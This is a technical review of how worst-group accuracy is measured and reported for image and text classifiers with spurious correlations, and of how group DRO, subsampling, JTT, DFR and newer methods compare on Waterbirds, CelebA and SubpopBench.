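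*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which studies learning from the preferences of different groups of people, specifies that it takes the worst group within each data split and seed before averaging over 50 seeds and 100 splits. It notes that the result is not the worst of the displayed group means. To compare two methods, it subtracts one's score from the other's within each split and seed and then averages the differences, because checking whether the methods' separate intervals overlap does not test their difference.

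### Why the minimum comes out too low

Each group's measured accuracy is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy, but the lowest measured accuracy underestimates the lowest true accuracy on average, because it is more likely to come from a group that happened to draw difficult test examples.

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 90% on every group, and each group has 180 test examples. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is then 2.24 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of four is on average 1.03 standard errors below the mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is about 87.7%. With 64 groups, the lowest score is on average about 2.34 standard errors below the mean, which gives 84.8%. Increasing the number of groups from four to 64 therefore lowers the expected worst-group accuracy by almost three points, although the classifier is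 equally accurate in both cases.

The bias is largest when the groups are equally difficult for the classifier, and nearly vanishes when one group is far worse than the rest. This can reverse a ranking. With 180 examples in each of four groups, the classifier above, which is 90% accurate on every group, has an expected score of 87.7%. A classifier that is 88% accurate on one group and 97% on the others has an expected score of 88.0%, so it would rank higher on average even though its true worst-group accuracy is lower. Methods that even out accuracy across groups are therefore at a small disadvantage. The effect is milder on CelebA because three of the four test groups are large. A classifier that was 90% accurate on all four would score about 89%.

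Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, analyse the same effect for test sets with K subjects and K styles, and so K² groups. They treat the group accuracies as independent draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write the expected minimum as

$$\mathbb{E}[\min]=\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\log K^2}$$

The direction is right, but the square root is only a rough guide. For normally distributed scores it is an upper limit on the expected shortfall, and it overestimates the shortfall when there are few groups. With the figures above it gives 86.3% for 4 groups and 83.6% for 64. Mussard and colleagues add that having more groups also raises the chance of including one that really is very hard, so a lower minimum isn't always an artefact.

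The bias also distorts the interval, because an ordinary 95% interval assumes that the evaluator picked the group before seeing the scores. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of groups. For 180 examples at 90% accuracy, this widens the margin from 4.4 points to 5.6 with four groups and 7.5 with 64. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops bounds that hold for all groups at once and take group size into account. It explains that a single margin for every group must be wide enough for the smallest, which makes it uselessly wide for the large ones.

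Another option is to find the worst group on the validation set and then report that group's accuracy on the test set. This avoids the downward bias because the test data isn't used to choose the group. The score will be too high if the chosen group isn't the true worst group, so the evaluator should still report the test accuracy of every group.

### Averaging the few worst groups

Mussard and colleagues found a practical problem with the single minimum. On their smaller or harder datasets, worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero as the number of groups grew, even where average accuracy stayed fairly high. When every method scores near zero, the measure can't rank them. They propose the mean of the M lowest group accuracies, which they call top-M worst-group accuracy. With the accuracies sorted from lowest to highest, $a_{(1)}\le a_{(2)}\le\dots$, it is

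$$\mathrm{WGA}_M=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}a_{(m)}$$

They use accuracy on the three worst groups to choose training settings on the validation set, but keep ordinary worst-group accuracy for the final test so that their results remain comparable with earlier ones. Their experiment used a training method that reduces every group to the size of the smallest, with 50 runs for each configuration. With 64 groups, choosing settings by the three worst groups gave higher final worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst on five of six datasets. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 94.2% on birds, the largest gain, and from 59.5% to 66.9% on plants. The gain on airplanes was within the error bars, and accuracy on dogs fell from 34.9% to 34.3%. With 16 groups, choosing by the three worst helped on only three of the six datasets.

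Averaging the three lowest group accuracies makes the measure less sensitive to one group scoring low by chance, but most of the downward bias remains. In the example with 64 groups at 90% accuracy, the three lowest scores average about 85.5%, compared with 84.8% for the lowest alone. The number of groups averaged, M, should also depend on how many groups the dataset has. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each, so averaging the lowest three is close to an ordinary average and there is little reason to do it.

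### Scores between the mean and the worst group

Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, object that group-balanced and worst-group accuracy are only the two ends of a range. They define a partial-worst score, δ-worst accuracy, which finds the worst mixture within a set distance of a reference mixture:

$$\min_{q}\sum_g q_g a_g\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(q,r)\le\delta$$

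Here r is the set of reference weights, q is the set of weights for a possible test mixture, and D measures how far apart they are. At δ = 0, the score is the average accuracy under the reference weights. When δ is large enough, the score is worst-group accuracy.

Several distance measures work, and the easiest to use by hand is the total share of the data that has to change group. Under this measure, the worst mixture moves weight from the group with the highest accuracy to the one with the lowest. For the classifier in the first table, every 10 points of weight moved from landbirds on land to waterbirds on land lowers accuracy by 3.95 points.

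| Share of the data that may move | Starting from equal weights | Starting from training weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.9% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 79.9% | 93.6% |
| 25% | 74.0% | 87.6% |
| any amount | 60.0% | 60.0% |

This summary is most informative for someone who knows the deployed mixture roughly and can say how far it might drift. But the result depends on r, D and δ, so scores aren't comparable between papers that choose these differently. Top-M worst-group accuracy belongs to the same family, since it is the lowest accuracy on any mixture in which no group has more than 1/M of the weight.

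Wei and colleagues also describe stratified scores, which are common when there are many classes. The evaluator sorts classes into common, intermediate and rare strata by their number of training examples, with cut-offs such as 100 and 20, and averages accuracy within each stratum. Wei and colleagues consider the cut-offs a matter of judgement, and a stratum's average can still hide a class with very low accuracy.

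### Averages over attributes and datasets

If the test data record several spurious attributes, such as the background and the extra object in UrbanCars, an evaluator can form groups using one attribute at a time, compute the worst-group accuracy for each attribute, and average the results. This avoids the tiny groups that come from crossing all the attributes, and it suits comparisons of methods meant to handle many kinds of bias. However, the average can hide poor accuracy on one attribute. For example, worst-group accuracies of 90%, 88% and 40% average 73%, so an evaluator should also report the lowest.

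Averages over datasets also need care, because a single dataset can determine which method ranks higher. Across four datasets, Idrissi and colleagues report a mean worst-group accuracy of 80.5% for Group DRO and 78.8% for a simpler method that cuts groups to equal size. Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it is 9.1 points ahead. On the other three datasets, the simpler method averages 82.2% and Group DRO 81.3%.

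### The gap between best and worst

The gap between the highest and lowest group accuracy measures how unequally a classifier performs across groups. It suits fairness questions, where the inequality itself is the concern. However, a developer can narrow the gap by lowering accuracy on the best groups. For example, accuracies of 62% and 60% have a smaller gap than 95% and 85%. The gap should therefore be reported with worst-group accuracy.

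Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that sampling error inflates the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, along with other common measures of inequality between groups. If every group has 180 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected gap is 4.6 points with four groups and 10.5 points with 64, although the true gap is zero. They warn that a developer who responds to an inflated gap by retraining with fairness constraints may needlessly make the model worse for every group.

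They recommend the variance of the group accuracies, because there the bias has an exact formula. With K groups, true accuracies $\mu_k$, measured accuracies $Y_k$ and standard errors $\sigma_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y)]=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2$$

The evaluator can estimate the last term from the group sizes and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a further correction because the usual bootstrap, which redraws the test set at random many times and recomputes the score, adds a second layer of sampling noise. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator removes both layers. On a census income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

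### What to put in the report

- The test set and the version of its labels, with the rule that defines the groups and when the evaluator chose it.
- Every group's name, number of test examples and accuracy, with the worst group marked.
- An interval for the worst group, and whether it allows for the number of groups.
- The average, with its weights stated. Group-balanced accuracy is the easiest to reproduce from the table of groups.
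- The number of training runs, whether ± means a standard deviation or a standard error, and whether the minimum came before or after averaging over runs.
- For a comparison of methods, the difference on the same test examples, with its own interval.
- The data and the score used to choose the training settings.

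## Training methods to compare and the group labels they need

A training method's worst-group accuracy is hard to judge without scores for simpler methods on the same data. On the worst Waterbirds group, standard training scores 60%, but Idrissi and colleagues got 89.1% by discarding about 95% of the training images and running standard training on the rest. A new method that scores 88% is therefore no better than this simple one, despite its large gain over standard training on all the images. An evaluation should include standard training, some form of group balancing, and an established method that uses the same group labels as the new one. All of them should start from the same pretrained network and get the same number of tuning trials.

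Methods should be compared with the same group labels, because a method that has them for every training image has an advantage. The table lists the usual baselines and where each one uses group labels.

| Method | What it changes | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | nothing | no | tuning only |
| Class balancing | how often each label appears | no | tuning only |
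| Just Train Twice (JTT) | weight of the images an early network gets wrong | no | tuning only |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | the final layer | no | fitting the final layer, and tuning |
| Group reweighting or subsampling | how often each group appears | yes | tuning only |
| Group DRO | weight of each group, according to its loss | yes | tuning only |

Developers who lack group labels for tuning can use worst-class accuracy instead, at some cost in the final score.

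### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss of standard training with the largest of the group averages. Sagawa and colleagues write the objective as

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g and $g_i$ is the group of example i. Each training example needs a group label. The network never receives that label as an input, so it can make predictions later on data whose groups nobody knows.

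Computing every group's loss over the whole training set before each step would be too slow. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm instead gives each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights summing to 1, and changes the weights gradually.

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
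2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell)$, where ℓ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network on the example, scaling the step by the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell$.

Suppose the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.1, the value Idrissi and colleagues used, and each of the four Waterbirds groups starts with a weight of 25%. Suppose also that the losses stay at 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.8 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water. After ten draws from each group, the weights are 12%, 25%, 51% and 12%. In real training, the loss on waterbirds on land would fall as that group's weight rose, and weight would then move to whichever group had the highest loss.

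The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of passes through the data. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, its error after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that it works on them is experimental.

### When a network fits every training image

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training and with group DRO under three settings. The first was the usual one, with a weak penalty on large parameters and 300 passes through Waterbirds or 50 through CelebA. The second used a much stronger penalty, and the third stopped training after a single pass. The table gives test accuracies.

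| Setting | Method | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA average | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Usual | Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | Standard | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| One pass | Standard | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
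| One pass | Group DRO | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With the usual settings, group DRO matched standard training on CelebA and beat it by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods' results as similar on all three datasets.

Group DRO achieved so little because its networks fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Losses can't be negative, so the average loss $\bar L$ is at least as large as any one group's contribution to it, $\alpha_g L_g$. This gives

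$$L_g\le\frac{\bar L}{\alpha_g}$$

For waterbirds on land, $\alpha_g$ is 1.2%, so their loss is at most 86 times the average. If the average loss falls to zero, so does the loss on every group. A network that fits every example perfectly therefore minimises both the standard and group DRO objectives. The group weights also have almost no effect by then, because they multiply gradients that are close to zero.

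A network can fit the rare images without learning what distinguishes a waterbird. Idrissi and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset in which each example has one core feature, one spurious feature that is quicker to learn, and 1,200 features of random noise. A classifier with standard training relied on the spurious feature for the majority groups and memorised the minority examples by their noise. New minority examples have different noise, so worst-group accuracy is low on the test set even when it is 100% on the training set.

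Regularisation, which means limiting how closely a network can fit its training data, changes this. Sagawa and colleagues used an ℓ2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, and raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The networks could no longer fit every image, and standard training lost accuracy on the rare groups. Its worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy at 97.5% and 93.4%, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test set.

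Regularisation alone made standard training worse on the rare groups. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. Each method therefore needs its own tuning, because applying group DRO's strong regularisation to standard training will exaggerate the benefit of group DRO.

The best kind of regularisation also depends on the model. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI, stronger penalties didn't help, but stopping after three passes through the data instead of 20 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. Standard training stayed at 66.0%.

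### The size adjustment

Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. On Waterbirds, the drop for group DRO was 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

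The added term is a rough estimate of how much the group's loss will rise on new data. The developer tunes C. The divisor $\sqrt{n_g}$ comes from theoretical bounds on this rise, which shrink with group size in the same way.

With C = 2, the setting with the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If these two groups tie for the worst adjusted loss, the training loss must be 0.23 lower on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on land. On CelebA, the same C makes the term 0.05 for blond men and 0.01 for non-blond women. This gap is much smaller because even the smallest CelebA group has 1,387 images.

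The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%, or two more correctly classified portraits. Adding the same term to standard training would have no effect, because the terms average to a constant that doesn't depend on the network.

### Reweighting and subsampling

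Group reweighting draws training examples so that every group is equally common in each batch, on average. Group subsampling discards images from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA. Both methods need group labels on the training images.

Class reweighting and class subsampling balance the classes rather than the groups, so they need no group labels. They solve only part of the problem, because balancing the classes doesn't remove correlations within them. In CelebA, for example, it corrects for "not blond" being the more common label but leaves the correlation between hair color and gender.

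Group reweighting resembles group DRO with fixed weights. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting yields the same solution as group DRO. They also constructed an example with a non-convex loss, two data points, and one parameter, where no fixed weighting does. The group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6. Under any weighting, the solution fits one point well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

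Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of these methods, ran each combination five times, and tuned by worst-group validation accuracy. The scores are means over the five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 39 |
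| JTT | no | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74 |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 39 |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 19 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 39 |

Group subsampling comes within 1.3 points of group DRO on CelebA and beats it on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Each pass takes about an eighth as long. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it before more complex methods.

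In the MultiNLI column, class subsampling scores 2.7 points lower than standard training, even though the two methods are nearly identical there. MultiNLI's three labels are almost equally common, so class subsampling discards only 309 of its 206,175 training examples.

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI is 8.4 points higher than the next method's. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are a mild cue that appears in few sentences, and that balancing is too drastic a remedy because subsampling discards most of the data to remove the cue's correlation with the label. Sagawa and colleagues had also found balancing weak on MultiNLI, where group reweighting reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO. MultiNLI is therefore a useful test for methods meant to improve on balancing.

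Reweighting needs regularisation for the same reason as group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. In a linear classifier trained without regularisation on data it can separate, the boundary eventually depends only on the training points closest to it. Reweighting the points doesn't move that boundary, but subsampling can remove some of the points that determine it.

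They also argue that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling, because training ends before it has used most of the majority images. They report that three passes over CelebA use 44% of these images. But if one pass means as many draws as there are training images, a single pass would use 44% and three would use about 83%, so the resemblance is weaker than they suggest.

### Why discarding data can help

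Subsampling succeeds even though learning theory usually predicts that more training data lowers expected error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. In this setting, standard training tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, midway between the two classes' nearest points. Its position depends on each class's most extreme examples, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme ones.

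Suppose a classifier sorts single numbers into two classes. Both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the negative class centred on −4 and the positive class on +4. The fairest cut-off is 0. The training set has 10,000 negative examples and 100 positive ones.

1. The largest of the 10,000 negative numbers typically lies about 3.7 above its mean, at −0.3.
2. The smallest of the 100 positive numbers typically lies about 2.3 below its mean, at 1.7.
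3. The cut-off goes halfway between them, at 0.7, which is closer to the rare class.
4. About 4.8 in 10,000 new positive examples fall on the wrong side.
5. With only 100 negative examples, the two extremes are symmetrical and the cut-off lies near 0. The error rate is then about 0.3 in 10,000 for each class.

Discarding 99% of the negative examples therefore cuts the error on the rare class to about a fifteenth of what it was, but raises the error on the common class, which was close to zero. With uniform distributions, which have sharp edges, a sample of 100 reaches almost as far as a sample of 10,000, so the cut-off barely moves and discarding data makes no difference.

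When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the same effect tilts the boundary instead of shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove versions of both results for data with many noise dimensions and report supporting experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The theory applies most directly to the final layer of a network, which is a linear classifier. It assumes fixed features, whereas subsampling during full training also changes what the network learns. The abstract attributes the effect to heavy tails, but the analysis covers only bounded and Gaussian-like distributions, which count as light-tailed.

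### Just Train Twice

JTT, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to upweight the rare groups without knowing which images belong to them.

1. Train a network in the standard way for a small number of passes.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Make a new training set in which each of those examples appears $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times and the others appear once.
4. Train a second network on this set in the standard way.

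The method assumes that an early network relies on the spurious attribute, so its errors should be concentrated in the groups where that attribute is misleading. Suppose this network misclassifies 30 of the 56 waterbirds on land, 60 landbirds on water, 35 landbirds on land and 10 waterbirds on water. If each misclassified image appears 50 times in the training set, waterbirds on land grow from 1.2% of the set to 13.4%, and landbirds on land shrink from 73.0% to 45.7%.

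JTT trains without group labels, but it requires tuning the length of the first training stage and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$. If the first stage runs too long, the network fits every image and leaves no errors to upweight. If it is too short, the errors may include many ordinary images. Developers usually choose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues found that JTT takes almost twice as long as standard training. It scored only 0.3 points higher than class reweighting on CivilComments and lower on the other three datasets. Class reweighting is therefore a necessary baseline for any method that trains without group labels.

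In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) adapt group DRO to training data where only some examples have group labels. They avoid guessing the missing labels because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could cause harm and a right one could breach privacy. Instead, they train against the assignment of unlabelled examples to groups that gives the highest loss, allowing an example to belong partly to several groups. The assignment must agree with the known labels and keep each group's share within a tolerance ε of its estimated share.

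If the true assignment is among those allowed, this objective is never lower than the true group DRO objective, so reducing it also limits the loss on the real worst group. The tolerance must be small relative to the rarest group's share. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set, so a tolerance of half a percentage point would allow assignments in which their share is anywhere from 0.4% to 1.4%. The shares must also come from a representative sample, and people who withhold their gender or age may differ from those who don't.

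### Last-layer retraining on balanced data

DFR, a 2023 method from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, retrains only a network's last layer, using group-balanced data. The network may already represent the shape of the bird well but give the background too much weight in that layer. Retraining the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the whole network.

1. Train a network in the standard way, without group labels.
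2. Freeze everything except the final layer.
3. Compute the features of a held-out set that has group labels, usually the validation set.
4. Fit a new final layer h on those features, giving every group equal weight.

The objective for step 4, as *ProME* states it, is

$$\min_h\ \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g^{\mathrm{val}}}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(h(z(x_i)),y_i)+\gamma\lVert h\rVert^2$$

Here $z(x_i)$ are the frozen features, |G| is the number of groups, $n_g^{\mathrm{val}}$ is the number of held-out examples in group g, and γ sets the penalty strength. On Waterbirds, DFR needs group labels for 1,199 images instead of 4,795. An evaluator should still count it as a method that learns from group labels, because its final layer depends directly on them.

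A variant fits the last layer on group-balanced training data instead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that it scored 90.2% on the worst Waterbirds group and 80.7% on the worst CelebA group, while group DRO scored 90.6% and 89.3%. The CelebA gap may arise because the network had already trained on the images used to fit the last layer, so their features look cleaner than those of new images. On Waterbirds, the variant had higher average accuracy than group DRO (97.0% against 92.7%) and almost the same worst-group accuracy, so a comparison should report both measures.

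### SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to find out whether results from a few familiar datasets hold more widely. They ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets (their project page now lists 13) of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and trained over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the one that did best on the validation set, and ran it again with three random seeds.

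The main results come from the hardest setting, with no group labels for training or validation. Methods designed for groups then treat each class as a group, so "group DRO" in these results means DRO over classes. Two of the 17 methods, Mixup and LISA, have identical scores on every dataset. Both train on blends of images, and LISA probably reduces to Mixup when it has no attribute labels to guide which images it blends.

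The table compares standard training with whichever method did best on each dataset. Picking the highest of 17 scores exaggerates the gains a little, so gains of a few points may be noise. The table omits Living-17 because its published entries are average accuracies.

| Dataset | Kinds of shift | Standard training | Best method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | spurious correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0 |
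| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% | 16.5 |
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% | 19.9 |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays) | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 50.1% | 61.8% | 11.7 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | class imbalance | 80.4% | 84.0% | 3.6 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% | 34.1 |
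| CivilComments | attribute and class imbalance | 63.2% | 68.6% | 5.4 |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% | 0.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% | 0.1 |
| NICO++ | attribute and class imbalance, unseen attributes | 35.0% | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| ImageNetBG | unseen attributes | 76.8% | 78.2% | 1.4 |

The large gains are all on datasets with spurious correlation or class imbalance. Where attribute imbalance is the only shift, even the best method gains less than half a point. Yang and colleagues conclude that there has been no progress on unseen attributes, and the small gains on NICO++ and ImageNetBG fit that conclusion. The 3-point gain on NICO++ is within the 4.1-point spread of the standard-training runs. Several methods score exactly 33.3% or 25.0% on NICO++ in all three runs, which suggests that its worst group has only a few test images.

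Yang and colleagues balanced the training data separately for the feature extractor and the final classifier to see where the gains come from. They then averaged the percentage-point changes in worst-group accuracy across the datasets dominated by each kind of shift.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
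| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlation and class imbalance, standard training had learned adequate features and only the classifier needed rebalancing, so DFR and other methods that retrain the final layer performed best overall. For attribute imbalance, only better features helped. Yang and colleagues call this gain notable, but at 1.1 points it is small compared with the variation between runs on several of the datasets. For unseen attributes, neither rebalancing the classifier nor improving the features helped, as expected with no examples of the missing groups to balance.

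SubpopBench's result for attribute imbalance depends on the lack of group labels. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so balancing them has no effect. Group DRO with real group labels gained over 10 points on MultiNLI in both Sagawa's and Idrissi's experiments. SubpopBench is therefore evidence that methods without group labels perform poorly on attribute imbalance, but not that the problem is unsolvable.

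DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds also needs careful interpretation, since the next best method scored 77.5%. DFR usually fits the final layer on validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, so weighting the two classes equally also weights the four groups equally. If SubpopBench uses this procedure, DFR benefits from the balanced groups without using any group labels. A validation set with the same skew as the training data would not give it this advantage.

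### The same method in different papers

Published scores for a single method vary too much for an evaluator to safely copy a baseline from another paper. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA.

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues | Idrissi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7%, 47.8% | 85.5%, 79.7% | 69.1%, 57.6% |
| JTT | – | 85.6%, 75.6% | 71.2%, 48.3% |
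| Group DRO | 91.4%, 88.9% | 87.1%, 86.9% | 73.1%, 68.3% (over classes) |

All three teams fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Sagawa and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues both tuned by worst-group validation accuracy. Sagawa's team fixed the batch size and tried three penalty strengths, while Idrissi's team searched over learning rate, penalty strength and batch size. The best setting Idrissi's team found for standard training on Waterbirds used a batch size of four. With this wider search, standard training gained 22 points on Waterbirds and 32 on CelebA, and group DRO's lead over it on Waterbirds shrank from 28 points to under 2.

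When a new method beats standard training by 25 points, most of that lead may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation*, a 2025 comparison, still lists standard training at 62.6% and 47.7%. The only reliable fix is to rerun the baselines, and group subsampling takes so little compute that limited resources rarely justify leaving it out.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

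The table groups recent scores by the labels each method uses. The first two rows come from SubpopBench, the ProME row comes from its own paper, and the others come from the 2025 comparison.

| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| None | Class-balanced resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Validation set, for tuning | JTT | 83.8% | 81.5% |
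| Validation set, for tuning | CnC | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Validation set, for fitting and tuning | SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Validation set, for fitting and tuning | ProME (2026) | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Training and validation sets | Group DRO | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Training and validation sets | PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Training and validation sets | Hierarchical group DRO (2025) | 90.8% | 90.4% |

CnC trains a second network to give similar features to images with the same label but different spurious attributes. SSA uses the labelled validation set to infer group labels for the training set. PDE starts training on a small group-balanced set and adds the rest of the data in stages.

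Hierarchical group DRO allows for the possibility that a rare group's few training images don't represent it well. For each training image, it shifts the features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then applies the group DRO update to the shifted version. The shift is limited to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, which, like the size adjustment, is larger for smaller groups. On the standard test sets, it beat group DRO by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA.

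Hierarchical group DRO had a larger advantage than in either of the standard tests when the make-up of the rare group changed between training and testing. In one paper's own experiment, the blond men in the training set all lacked glasses and those in the test set all wore them. Hierarchical group DRO scored 72.1% on the worst group, compared with 59.8% for group DRO and 56.3% for PDE.

ProME uses group labels only in its last stage. After some standard training, it measures how much closer each image's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It splits the training set at the median of this measure and continues training with a penalty on differences between the two halves. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network on the group-labelled validation set and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy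 on that set.

Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images have a bird on the "wrong" background, so even a perfect split would leave these rare images at 10% of the lower half. In a matched comparison, ProME's way of choosing the halves gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% before last-layer retraining, compared with 69.0% when a separate, frozen network chose them. After retraining, the scores were 90.3% and 90.6%, so ProME's method no longer had an advantage. An evaluator could get a fairer baseline by applying the same retraining to a network with standard training.

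*ProME* compares its results with published baseline scores instead of rerunning the baselines, so differences in tuning may affect the ranking. Its average over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments is 87.0%, 3.1 points above the next-best method with the same label access. At least 2.2 of those points come from CivilComments, where ProME scored 78.7% and the best earlier entry scored 72.2%.

The top scores on the two image datasets have barely improved since 2019, when Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. ProME's 93.1% on Waterbirds amounts to about 11 more correct images out of 642, and PDE's 91.0% on CelebA to about four more out of 180. Both gains are within the margin of error for a single test set. Rudner and colleagues' 2024 comparison already included Waterbirds scores of up to 93.8%.

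The clearer improvement is that methods now need fewer group labels to reach such scores. In 2019, group DRO used group labels for 4,795 training images on Waterbirds and 162,770 on CelebA, as well as the validation labels. SSA and ProME reach similar accuracy with only the validation labels, which cover 1,199 images on Waterbirds and 19,867 on CelebA. CnC uses those labels only for tuning and comes within a percentage point of group DRO on CelebA.

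## Choosing hyperparameters and stopping points

A training method can produce thousands of different classifiers, one for each combination of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or penalty strength) and checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training). Developers usually keep the one with the highest average accuracy on the validation set, but average accuracy is a poor guide when performance on a rare group matters.

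Choosing settings by average accuracy can lead to much lower worst-group accuracy. Among the group DRO networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA, the one with the usual settings had the highest average accuracy, 2.9 points above the one stopped after a single pass through the data. But its worst-group accuracy was 47 points lower, less than half that of the early-stopped network. Choosing by average accuracy would also select the group DRO network with the lowest worst-group accuracy of the three trained on Waterbirds. These are test accuracies, so the figures would differ slightly on validation data.

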